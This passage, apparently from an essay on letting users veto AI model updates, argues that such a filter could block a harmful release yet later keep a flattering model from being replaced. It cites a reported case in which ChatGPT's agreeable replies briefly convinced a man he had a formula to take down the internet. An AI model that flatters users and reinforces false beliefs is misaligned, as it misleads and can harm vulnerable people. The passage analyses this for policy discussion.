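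The filter might also have prevented the problem, since somebody would surely have vetoed the update before its release. As in the courtyard, the outcome depends on the starting point. The filter would have kept the flattering model from users on 23 April, but by 26 April it would have prevented anyone from replacing that model.

A company can reduce this danger by making every update temporary unless users renew it, as in the five-option example. But a trial has to end, and users notice some faults only afterward. Platformer describes a *New York Times* investigation of a man whose long conversations with ChatGPT had briefly convinced him that he had found a formula that could take down the internet. While he believed it, he might well have vetoed any update that made the model tell him he was wrong.
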